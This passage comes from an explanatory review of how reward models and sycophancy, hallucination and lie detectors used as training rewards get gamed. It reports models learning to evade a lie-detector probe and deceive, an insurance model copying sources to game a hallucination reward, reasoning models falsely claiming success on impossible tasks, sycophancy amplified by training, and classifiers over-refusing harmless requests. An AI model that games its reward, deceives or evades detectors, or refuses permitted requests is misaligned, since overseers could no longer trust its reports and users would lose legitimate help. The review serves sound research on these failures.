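| 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The worst reply earns the highest reward, but it is so rare that reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88 before training. Under the formula above, lowering β at first raises average quality from 0.74 to about 0.86, because the best reply displaces the mediocre one. Lowering β further makes the worst reply more common. At β = 0.005, it makes up 69% of the output and average quality is 0.55. A developer who checked the reward before training, or early on, would have found nothing wrong.

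The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and surface features dominate the score on those outputs. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small real case in which training a legal-reasoning model on a reward for surface features increased those features but lowered accuracy on 84 held-out examples.

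### Which surface features reward models favour

Many developers get their rewards from a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies and then scores new replies. Its training data can contain the same kinds of giveaway as the data used to train a sycophancy or hallucination detector.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for five of them: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took replies to 100 questions and had a language model rewrite each reply to contain more of it. They then had the model reverse the change, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

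On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For the reward models, disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. Across the five features, the amount of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's choices. The opposite signs matter more, because they mean the reward models tended to favour what people slightly disliked.

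Some of this probably came from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one reply used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, so a fairly weak tendency in the data may have become a strong one in the reward models.

In the sycophancy test, the judges chose the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs and people chose it in about half, while the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. The test mostly covers flattering language. For example, one sycophantic rewrite tells a user who asked about exercise that they are "absolutely right to ask", which doesn't endorse a mistake. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether these models would reward agreement with a false claim when it comes without flattery.

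To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither reply had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the reply that people had rejected. They kept its label and trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Scores on a general benchmark for reward models barely changed.

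It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did. The rise for sycophancy is only about four pairs in 100, so it could also be chance. A more basic weakness of the method for sycophancy is that the flattering reply is the rejected one in every added pair, and it was already worse before the flattery was added. A reward model can fit these pairs by penalising flattering words, which would replace one lexical shortcut with its opposite.

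Newer reward models show signs of overcorrecting for length in this way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. An older model favoured long answers. The developers of several recent models had selected training data to remove that bias, and these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Like many judges, the reward models also penalised hedged answers.

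Fein and colleagues then tested agreement on questions that each reward model could answer correctly by itself. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. The oldest model, at 63%, sided with the user about as often when the user was right (60%), so its agreement barely depended on whether the user was right. The best model, at 24%, sided with users who were right 96% of the time. Removing a single direction from the models' activations reduced the length bias, but the same method couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without side effects such as less agreement with users who were right.

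### When training increases sycophancy

A reward model that sometimes favours agreement doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when it does, assuming that training follows the formula above. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on a reward learned from people's choices.)

Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and let *p* be the share of the starting model's replies that endorse it. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's endorsing replies, and *m*₀ the average over its other replies. Then

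change in the share of endorsing replies = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*.

If the starting model writes both kinds of reply to a prompt, training increases sycophancy on that prompt if and only if *m*₁ > *m*₀. Over a set of prompts, sycophancy increases if and only if the average change is positive. (Shapira and colleagues use β for what is 1/β here.) In the example with the penalty and the reward for agreeing, *m*₁ is 2.28, *m*₀ is 0.83 and *Z* is 1.26, so sycophancy rises by 24 percentage points, from 30% to 54%.

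When optimisation is weak, the condition depends on which kind of reply has the higher average reward. When it is strong, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring replies, so a few sycophantic replies with very high scores can reverse the direction. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero if the starting model hardly ever endorses the belief, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification is then effectively absent. That is true only if *m*₁ isn't far above *m*₀. In the three-reply example, the worst reply started at 2% and still came to dominate.

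Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the choices of the people who compared the replies. If those choices fit the statistical model used for training, agreement has a higher average reward than correction exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an endorsing reply over a correcting one are positive. People can therefore choose agreement more than half the time and still produce a reward that favours correction. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten the endorsing reply is chosen 60% of the time, and in the tenth it is so bad that it is chosen 1% of the time. It is chosen 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.1, so correction has the higher average reward.

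To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief to each. They instructed a model to write 64 replies endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing replies had the higher average reward. The researchers then used best-of-*N* selection, which draws *N* replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Replies written under explicit instructions may not resemble what the model would naturally write, but comparing their average rewards still predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

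Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction. If *m*₁ > *m*₀, subtracting β·log(*m*₁/*m*₀) from the reward of every endorsing reply keeps sycophancy exactly at its starting level. In the invented example, subtracting about 0.51 would bring sycophancy back from 54% to 30%. They prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The correction requires a detector that recognises agreement with false beliefs, and they warn that optimisation may exploit the detector's errors. If the detector responded only to "absolutely right", the correction would again penalise just the phrase.

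### Do people's choices favour agreement?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between replies. The chosen reply was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three.

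Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on such data could still learn to associate agreement in general with a high score. The choices also depended on who made them and how. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

### Rubrics that describe support as agreement

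The same researchers tested using a judge with a written rubric as the source of reward, which needs no human choices. They searched a list of 3,602 values for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophancy and picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy.

Several rubrics described the value as validation or deference. Under the supportiveness rubric, the judge had to favour replies that "validate their views" and penalise those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric favoured avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. Each value also had an opposite rubric, which usually put accuracy or honest criticism first.

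They trained Llama 3.2 3B separately with each rubric for 1,000 steps. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, a judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Afterwards, a different grader, given the validity of each claim, measured how often the model failed to challenge claims it should have challenged.

| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
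|---|---|
| Emphasises the value (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasises the opposite (average of 20) | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, the model trained with the value's rubric was more sycophantic than the one trained with its opposite. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, so it might have grown further with more training.

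This is good evidence that the wording of a rubric can push a model towards sycophancy, but the effect was small, only about 2 points above the neutral rubric. About a third of the average gap came from the opposite rubrics, many of which explicitly told the judge to reward corrections. The researchers also chose the values because they expected them to cause trouble. With 20 random values, the gap was positive for some and negative for others, such as intellectual objectivity.

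Even without a hidden shortcut, a judge that followed the supportiveness rubric perfectly would reward a reply that endorsed a user's mistake. Developers who want supportive replies could avoid this problem by writing rubrics that penalize validating false claims.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

When developers find that a reward favours a surface feature, they often subtract a penalty for it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what else such a penalty changes. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and a length penalty, with four runs at each of three penalty strengths. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

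| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty made replies shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate. Dropping hedges is an easy way to save words because reward models tend to score confident answers higher. This explains the added confidence better than the lost accuracy, since a model can leave out "I'm not sure" without changing its answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, however, didn't change.

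A length penalty could also favour sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and prompt. But in the training runs, the length penalty didn't significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

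Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a fixed set of test replies can't always reveal these side effects, even if the developer knows the true quality of every reply. Their proof uses four starting models that have the same reward, penalty and test set, and differ only in which features tend to occur together in their own replies. A length penalty lowers quality if a model's longer replies are usually its better ones, and raises it if they are usually worse. Test replies from another source don't show which is true of the model.

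Replies from the starting model are more useful, because a developer can weight each one by exp(reward/β) to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training moves the model far from where it started, because the estimate then depends on a few rare replies. A safer method is to run the training, or substitute best-of-*N* selection, which takes less compute, and then measure several features of the new replies as well as their quality. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough of these measurements to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

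## What happened when such detectors were used as rewards?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This is plausible, since a reward for agreeing can easily outweigh a penalty. But OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not describe a training run without the new reward.

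The checks before release didn't stop the update. Tests on fixed prompts generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

### OpenAI's sycophancy reward

To train GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

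On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before it answers. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

These are large improvements, but it is unclear how independent the measurements were. The card's section on sycophancy doesn't say what kind of grader produced the score, what it counted as sycophantic, or whether the same grader supplied both the reward and the results. It also doesn't compare the grader with human judgement, though for hallucinations the card reports that people agreed with OpenAI's grader on 75% of claims.

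The live test makes it unlikely that the model improved only on the test prompts. But a grader that relied on wording would have the same weakness on live traffic, so the drops of 69% and 75% could overstate the real change. In the invented example, a penalty on "absolutely right" reduced use of the phrase much more than it reduced sycophancy. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in much more than this reward, so the comparison can't show how much the reward contributed.

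OpenAI's averages could also hide flattery on particular subjects, such as moral questions. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, a later model, often praised users too much on those questions.

Papadatos and Freedman had earlier tried a milder version of this method in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), adding a linear sycophancy probe to best-of-*N* selection. Cundy and Gleave report in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) that this reduced sycophancy. Best-of-*N* selection puts less pressure on a detector than long training does, because it can make any given reply at most *N* times as likely. With *N* = 10, a reply that the model would write once in 1,000 attempts can appear at most once in 100.

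### Resisting users who are right

A sycophancy score can also fall because a model has started to contradict everyone. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this overcorrection.

Their own method, SMART, doesn't use a sycophancy detector. It rewards a model for a correct final answer and for each reasoning step that makes progress towards one:

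progress = uncertainty about the answer before the step − uncertainty after it.

Here uncertainty is the entropy of the model's distribution over answers. If a step moves the model from 50–50 between two answers to 90–10, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, so the progress is about 0.37 before normalisation. A step that made the model confident of a wrong answer would also score well by this measure, and only the reward for the final answer would count against it.

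To test for overcorrection, the researchers took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a hesitant user suggestion of the right answer. The table compares how often Qwen2.5-7B accepted these suggestions with how often it answered correctly when the user's suggestion was wrong. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common training method in which a model writes several replies to each prompt and is trained to favour those with above-average rewards. Here the reward depended only on the final answer.

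| Method | Correct when the user is wrong | Accepts the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Prompt to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Fine-tuning on disagreement made the model somewhat better at resisting wrong suggestions, but the fine-tuned model also rejected more than half of the right ones. It is hard to say how much of that rejection the fine-tuning caused without a figure for how often the original model rejected right suggestions. The nearest comparison is the step-by-step prompt, which involves no training.

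If a model accepted right and wrong suggestions at the same rate, its percentages in the two columns couldn't add up to more than 100. SMART's add up to about 130, so it must have distinguished good suggestions from bad ones to some extent, although the two tests used different questions. The totals for fine-tuning and GRPO are 68 and 87. These don't prove that the models accepted suggestions regardless of whether they were right, since a model can fail both tests because it lacks the knowledge to answer.

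The researchers defined the task so that the user is wrong in every training case. A model can therefore earn the reward by ignoring the user, and nothing in the training data penalises it for ignoring good advice. This would explain GRPO's low acceptance rate, even though its reward was for correct answers and not for disagreement. The same problem would arise with a perfect sycophancy detector if developers used it only on conversations in which users were wrong. OpenAI's section on sycophancy reports no test of how GPT-5 responds to users who are right.

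### When a lie detector produces honesty

Cundy and Gleave studied when training with a lie detector makes a model honest. They built 65,000 examples in which an assistant's system prompt contains information the assistant has a reason to hide. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual happened. Each example has a truthful reply and a deceptive one that contradicts the system prompt.

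One study assumed that expert labellers are expensive and that cheap ones prefer a lie they don't notice to a truthful reply. A linear probe, trained on 5% of the examples, read a Llama model's activations and flagged suspicious replies for an expert to check. A lie that escaped the probe earned 2 points, a truthful reply earned 1 and a detected lie earned −1.

Simulated labellers then choose between the two replies, with probabilities that depend on the points. They choose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. The paper gives 5% for the second figure, but its formula gives 12%. If the probe's recall is *r*, a lie scores 2 − 3*r* points on average, so indiscriminate lying scores higher than honesty only if the probe catches fewer than a third of lies.

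Cundy and Gleave trained models on these choices in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the fixed pairs of replies. In GRPO, the model writes its own replies, and a reward model trained on the same choices scores them. The table gives the results for three of the trained models and the original model.

| Model | Probe's recall during labelling | Deceptive replies |
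|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

GPT-4o decided which replies were deceptive, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. This makes it a reasonably independent check on the probe. Its errors could explain much of the 8% rate, but not the 93% rate.

With GRPO, more than 85% of replies were deceptive when the lie detector's recall was below roughly 70% to 75%. At a recall of 57%, lying indiscriminately would have earned only 0.29 points on average, compared with 1 for honesty. A model can therefore learn to evade a lie detector instead of becoming honest.

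Higher recall made honesty more likely but also meant more false alarms. The probe caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful replies, about 91% when it flagged 1%, and more than 99% only when it flagged over 10%.

A stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, also helped. When the detector's recall was about 70%, about 90% of replies were undetected lies under a weak penalty, but deception fell towards zero as the penalty grew. At a recall of about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. The penalty's benefit fits the reward formula, because the starting model was mostly honest. Developers who start from a less honest model, or who use weak penalties to get more out of training, shouldn't expect the same protection.

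DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of recall, and the strength of its KL penalty made little difference. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to DPO's lack of exploration. GRPO generates new replies during training and reinforces those that score well, whereas DPO learns only from existing replies. However, DPO usually improves a model less than methods like GRPO do.

It is less clear that the detector was necessary. At a recall of 80%, the scheme would need about 55,000 expert labels for 120,000 replies. Labelling the same number of random replies would also have made lying less rewarding than honesty on average, with no detector for the model to evade. The detector has a clearer advantage when lies are rare. If one reply in ten were a lie and the developer used a cheaper probe, about 18,000 labels would make lying less rewarding than honesty, provided that the model didn't learn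 to evade the probe, whereas 18,000 random checks wouldn't be enough.

Cundy and Gleave also tried a version that skips the expert and penalises every flagged reply, which is closer to using a detector's score directly as a reward. In preliminary runs, most replies were honest when the detector's recall was between 80% and 90%. Above 90%, deception rose again, possibly because the lower threshold also penalised many truthful replies. Much of that rise came from a single trained model, so it may not be reliable.

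Developers may also find it hard to know a probe's recall on the lies their own model would tell, which is the recall that matters. Cundy and Gleave took their training and test examples from the same dataset. A similar probe by Hollinsworth and colleagues did little or no better than chance when the model had deceived without being instructed to. A probe could therefore have over 90% recall on prewritten lies but far lower recall on the lies the model tells in training.

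### Rewards for admitting failure

A developer can do without a lie detector by choosing tasks where the truth is already known. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks had an obstacle the model couldn't remove, some browsing tools returned only errors, and some questions referred to an image that wasn't there. Any claim of success on an impossible task is false, so the grader doesn't have to work out what the model believes.

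The table compares the model with o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies, coding | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive replies, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Correct abstentions on AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. The model improved much less on AbstentionBench, which other researchers designed and which contains questions that are unanswerable or leave out necessary information. It failed to abstain on 47% of the questions where it should have, compared with 56% for o3. The model therefore did improve on an outside test, but much of its improvement seems specific to situations like those in training.

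### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, the most detailed study of a hallucination detector used as a reward, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to find and repair false claims in its own long answers. The method has four steps.

1. One probe marks each checkable claim in an answer, and another estimates whether the claim is false.
2. If that estimate is at least 0.7, the model receives a separate prompt about the claim. It can keep the claim, retract it or correct it, and it writes a short continuation that does so.
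3. One of two reward probes scores the result. The first estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right error, and the second estimates whether a correction replaces the error with something true.
4. Training makes high-scoring retractions and corrections more likely.

To train the probes, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web to check nearly five million claims from Gemma's answers and grade Gemma's attempts to repair the false ones. The corrections succeeded 14.7% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the retractions. Because retractions are easier, the researchers capped the reward for them at 0.65 and aimed for 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

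Scoring the first 300 steps of training with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

The researchers report 58% fewer hallucinations when the model writes 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim and the probes help choose one. The table shows the drop in false claims per answer, averaged over three runs.

| | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
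| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model, no repairs inserted | 15.8 |
| Trained model, repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| Same answers, counting the effect of the repairs | 7.4 |

Training alone reduced hallucinations by 10%. Inserting repairs into the answer accounts for another 35 percentage points, because the model makes fewer false claims after reading the repairs. The repairs themselves account for the remaining 13 points.

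Much of the 35 points doesn't depend on training. Inserting the original model's repairs cut false claims by about 26%, even though most of those repairs failed. Overall, the original model with the same monitoring reduced false claims by about 31%, and the trained model reduced them by about 57% without the 32 candidates, so the feature rewards added roughly 25 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the probes' training data reduced false claims by only 39% in a single run.

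### Did the model game the probes?

Prasad and colleagues checked several ways the model's reward could have risen without its answers becoming more accurate, such as by making fewer claims. Without inserted repairs, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini rated the trained model's answers above the original's 50.9% of the time, so their general quality hadn't noticeably changed. Scores on most standard benchmarks were also about the same, although the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

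The training setup was also designed to prevent gaming. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text, so the trained model can influence the score only by changing what it writes. This makes the probes effectively text-based detectors during training, and reading activations doesn't protect them from a shortcut in the wording. Gemma also judged whether each repair was readable and specific.

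Training had the side effect of making the model abandon true claims that the monitoring probes had wrongly flagged. It kept 29% to 44% of these claims before training and almost none afterwards. Keeping a claim always earned a reward of zero or less, so the model learned to change whatever was flagged. Similarly, models trained only on examples where the user is mistaken can learn to reject what users say in general.

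The trained model repaired about 58% of the false claims that the probes flagged, but it spoiled nearly every true claim that they flagged. At those rates, changing flagged claims helps directly only if more than about 63% of flags are correct. About 85% were correct in the experiment, so the spoiled claims did little damage. A monitoring probe that became less precise on a new subject could make the trained model's answers worse.

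In about 3% of answers, the repairs also disrupted the text. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model first corrected a false detail, then wrote that it wasn't familiar with the case. It kept discussing the case but repeatedly broke off to write that it didn't know it.

The main weakness in the evidence is that the final evaluation used the same Gemini prompts and tools as the probes' training data. If Gemini systematically accepted a certain kind of false correction, the probes could learn to reward it and the evaluation would count it as a success. The researchers checked labels by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. An evaluation by people who hadn't seen Gemini's verdicts would be stronger evidence.

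A text-based judge was a worse reward. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers rewarded the model with Gemma's own written grades, and it hallucinated more after training. They blame Gemma's poor ability to tell good repairs from bad ones. A later comparison supports this explanation. When choosing among 256 candidate repairs, the probes found a successful one for about 34% of the false claims caught, and the judge did so for about 22%. The comparison is weak evidence about stronger judges, because Gemini supplied the labels that made the probes useful.

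### An insurance model that copied its sources

In *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that gamed its reward. They based the reward on HHEM, a hallucination detector that checks whether a source document supports a summary, and had to revise the reward three times.

| Reward | What the model did |
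|---|---|
| Penalty for unsupported content | Copied the prompt word for word |
| Added a penalty for repeating word sequences from the source | Mixed Chinese and English |
| Added a requirement to use one language | Repeated the same sentence patterns |
| Added a penalty for repetitive patterns | The final version |

HHEM correctly gave the copied replies a low hallucination score, because a source document supports every sentence copied from it. The developers also wanted useful answers in the model's own words, but the reward didn't measure that.

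The second problem does involve a lexical shortcut, but it was in the penalty Zhu and colleagues had added. The penalty counted word sequences shared with the source, so switching languages could avoid it without necessarily adding anything to the source. Each new penalty removed the symptom the developers had just seen. That may be enough in practice, but it gives little assurance about behaviour nobody has noticed yet.

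The hallucination rate on HHEM fell from 2.8% for the starting model to 0.6% for the 32-billion-parameter insurance model. Because HHEM also shaped the reward, this is weak evidence that hallucinations became less common. In a separate blind comparison on real insurance questions, the larger insurance model was factual 92.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a general model with business fine-tuning. The insurance model thus had about 28% fewer failures than the general model, compared with the 79% drop on HHEM.

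The blind comparison supports the claim that the insurance model is more accurate, but it doesn't show how much of that accuracy came from the reward, because the model was also trained on a large amount of specialised data. In an experiment on a smaller model, training on such data raised a factuality score from 74.8 to 88.4 before any reinforcement learning.

### How much of this is about wording?

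Most of these failures came from imperfect rewards in general and would have happened even if the detectors had ignored wording completely. GPT-4o's thumbs-up reward favoured replies that users liked, HHEM did not penalise copying, and Gemma received no reward for maintaining a true claim.

The clearest lexical shortcut is in the trained models themselves. Beigi and colleagues trained models to keep a correct answer when a user replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure". They then reworded the challenge as "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect". The table shows how often Llama 2 7B stayed correct.

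| Method | Original challenge | Reworded challenge |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.4% | Not reported |
| Editing selected attention heads | 30.7% | 15.3% |
| GRPO | 36.6% | 16.7% |
| SMART | 51.6% | 38.9% |

The model trained with GRPO lost more than half of its accuracy when the challenge was reworded, even though the new phrase meant almost the same thing. Its reward depended on whether the answer was right, so the shortcut probably came from using the same challenge throughout training. A reward with no lexical shortcut can therefore still produce a model that resists sycophancy only when the challenge uses the wording from training.

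Cundy and Gleave found that their lie detector relied on wording to some extent, but it was evidently responding to more than familiar phrases. In one example they examined closely, a user asks whether outside auditors have verified an exhibit's environmental claims. The detector gave the false answer "Yes" a lie probability above 0.9999. Rewriting the same sentence as a denial made it true and lowered the probability to almost zero. False answers in Russian and in verse still scored above 0.999.

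The reward model in that study could partly predict the probe's mistakes. When the probe caught about 60% of lies, a version of the reward model trained directly on the points recognised about 70% of the lies the probe had missed and 80% of those the probe had caught. The mistakes therefore followed a pattern visible in the text. The probe may have been responding to wording, or it may have missed certain kinds of lie, such as subtle exaggerations. Comparing the probe's scores for many lies, each phrased in several ways, would help to distinguish these explanations.

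For GPT-5, the published figures don't show whether the sycophancy grader relied on wording. To check, people could label replies from before and after training and compare the grader's recall on the two sets. In the GRPO run with 57% recall, Cundy and Gleave's probe went on to miss almost all of the trained model's lies at the same threshold. Many of those lies still scored higher than truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

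## Can a detector be made to depend less on wording?

A developer can change a detector's training examples, the labelling method, or the information the detector receives. Better examples can stop a phrase from predicting the label, but they don't help if the labels themselves depend on the wording or if the text lacks information the detector needs.

### Keeping the words and reversing the intent

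In the invented sycophancy data, a detector gained a lot from checking for "absolutely right", but it would gain nothing if the phrase were equally common in both classes. Developers can even out the frequencies by adding examples that contain the suspicious words but not the behaviour.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies this idea to classifiers that screen users' requests before a chatbot answers them. It divides requests into 2,940 narrow subcategories and creates a harmless counterpart for every harmful one. The counterpart keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but has one of nine legitimate purposes, such as history, law or journalism. For example, "accelerant" and "ignition point" appear both in requests about committing arson and in requests about investigating it.

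A language model writes both requests in a pair together, imitating the style of a real request, so that their style doesn't reveal the label. The developers also add the same disguises, such as role-play, to both requests. They keep all versions of a pair in the same part of the data, so that no pair is split between the training and test sets.

The smaller classifier, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F₁ of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best competing open model. But the developers don't report results for a version trained without the pairs, so it is unclear how much the pairs contributed. The classifier's largest leads were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. The developers had used training examples from both collections as style references, so familiarity with those sources could explain part of the lead.

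The project also shows how one-sided data creates a shortcut. An early version included translations of only the harmful requests, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated both harmful and harmless requests. In their multilingual results, the smaller classifier wrongly flagged 22.5% of harmless requests in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, about the same as in English (22.1%), but the rate was still 68.5% for Indic languages and 62.7% for Southeast Asian ones. The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples in those languages, but harmful examples made up an even smaller share of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data.

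### What the pairs contribute

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, measured the effect of such pairs directly. They trained the model that answers requests, not a separate detector, but that model also has to recognise which requests are harmful. To find the words that trigger refusals, they hid one token of a harmful request at a time and calculated

sensitivity = |log p(refusal | token hidden) − log p(refusal | token visible)|,

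averaged over the tokens of the refusal. GPT-4o then wrote a harmless request using up to 15 of the most influential tokens, and training rewarded the model for answering it helpfully.

After ordinary reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model resisted 98.67% of 150 harmful requests but also refused 94.67% of their 150 harmless counterparts, so it barely distinguished between them. With DeShortcut-Align, it resisted 98.00% of the harmful requests and refused 32.67% of the harmless ones.

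The harmless test requests were made the same way as the training pairs. GPT-4o wrote only the harmless request in each pair, so the model could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model also wrongly refused fewer requests in three test sets from other researchers. The table gives the average for those sets. The last column shows how much the model's resistance to harmful requests dropped without the formatting markers that normally surround a user's message.

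| Training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests resisted | Drop without formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.3% | 99.9% | 6.5 points |
| With pairs | 28.7% | 98.4% | 12.9 points |
| With formatting remedy | 70.0% | 99.3% | 2.6 points |
| With both | 31.0% | 97.1% | 3.6 points |

The pairs account for nearly all of the reduction in wrongful refusals, but they also made the model about twice as dependent on formatting. The second remedy, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests even when it can't read the formatting markers, removed most of this new dependence. Lamparth and colleagues also saw one shortcut replace another when they penalised length.

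Liu and colleagues don't compare the pairs with the same number of ordinary harmless requests. Their closest comparison uses supervised fine-tuning. Training on harmless requests built around randomly chosen words cut wrongful refusals from 48.7% to 35.3%, while training on requests built around the most influential words cut them to 28.0%. About two thirds of the reduction therefore didn't depend on finding the most influential words. Using those words did preserve more of the model's resistance to harmful requests, which fell from 90.2% to 85.9%, compared with 80.2% for random words.

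A detector that ignores an informative word can be expected to lose some accuracy. Suppose 90% of the requests on a service that contain a certain word are harmful, and the rest of one such request favours harm by 4 to 1. Combining the two gives a 97% probability of harm. A detector trained on balanced pairs would ignore the word and estimate 80%. This loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if the word's meaning is likely to change, or if false alarms mostly affect people with a good reason to use it.

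### Comparable training for lie detectors

Both projects concern harmful requests. Wu and Wei applied the same principle to sycophancy by using pairs with identical replies, and von Klinski and colleagues did something similar for lies.

One study started from a probe trained on true and false statements about simple facts. In such data, the true statement is usually also the likelier one and the one that follows the user's instructions, so a probe could learn to detect truth, likelihood or obedience. The study added yes-or-no questions with a system prompt that demands the wrong answer. The wrong answer then follows the instructions, and the model gives it more than 99% of the probability, but it is still false.

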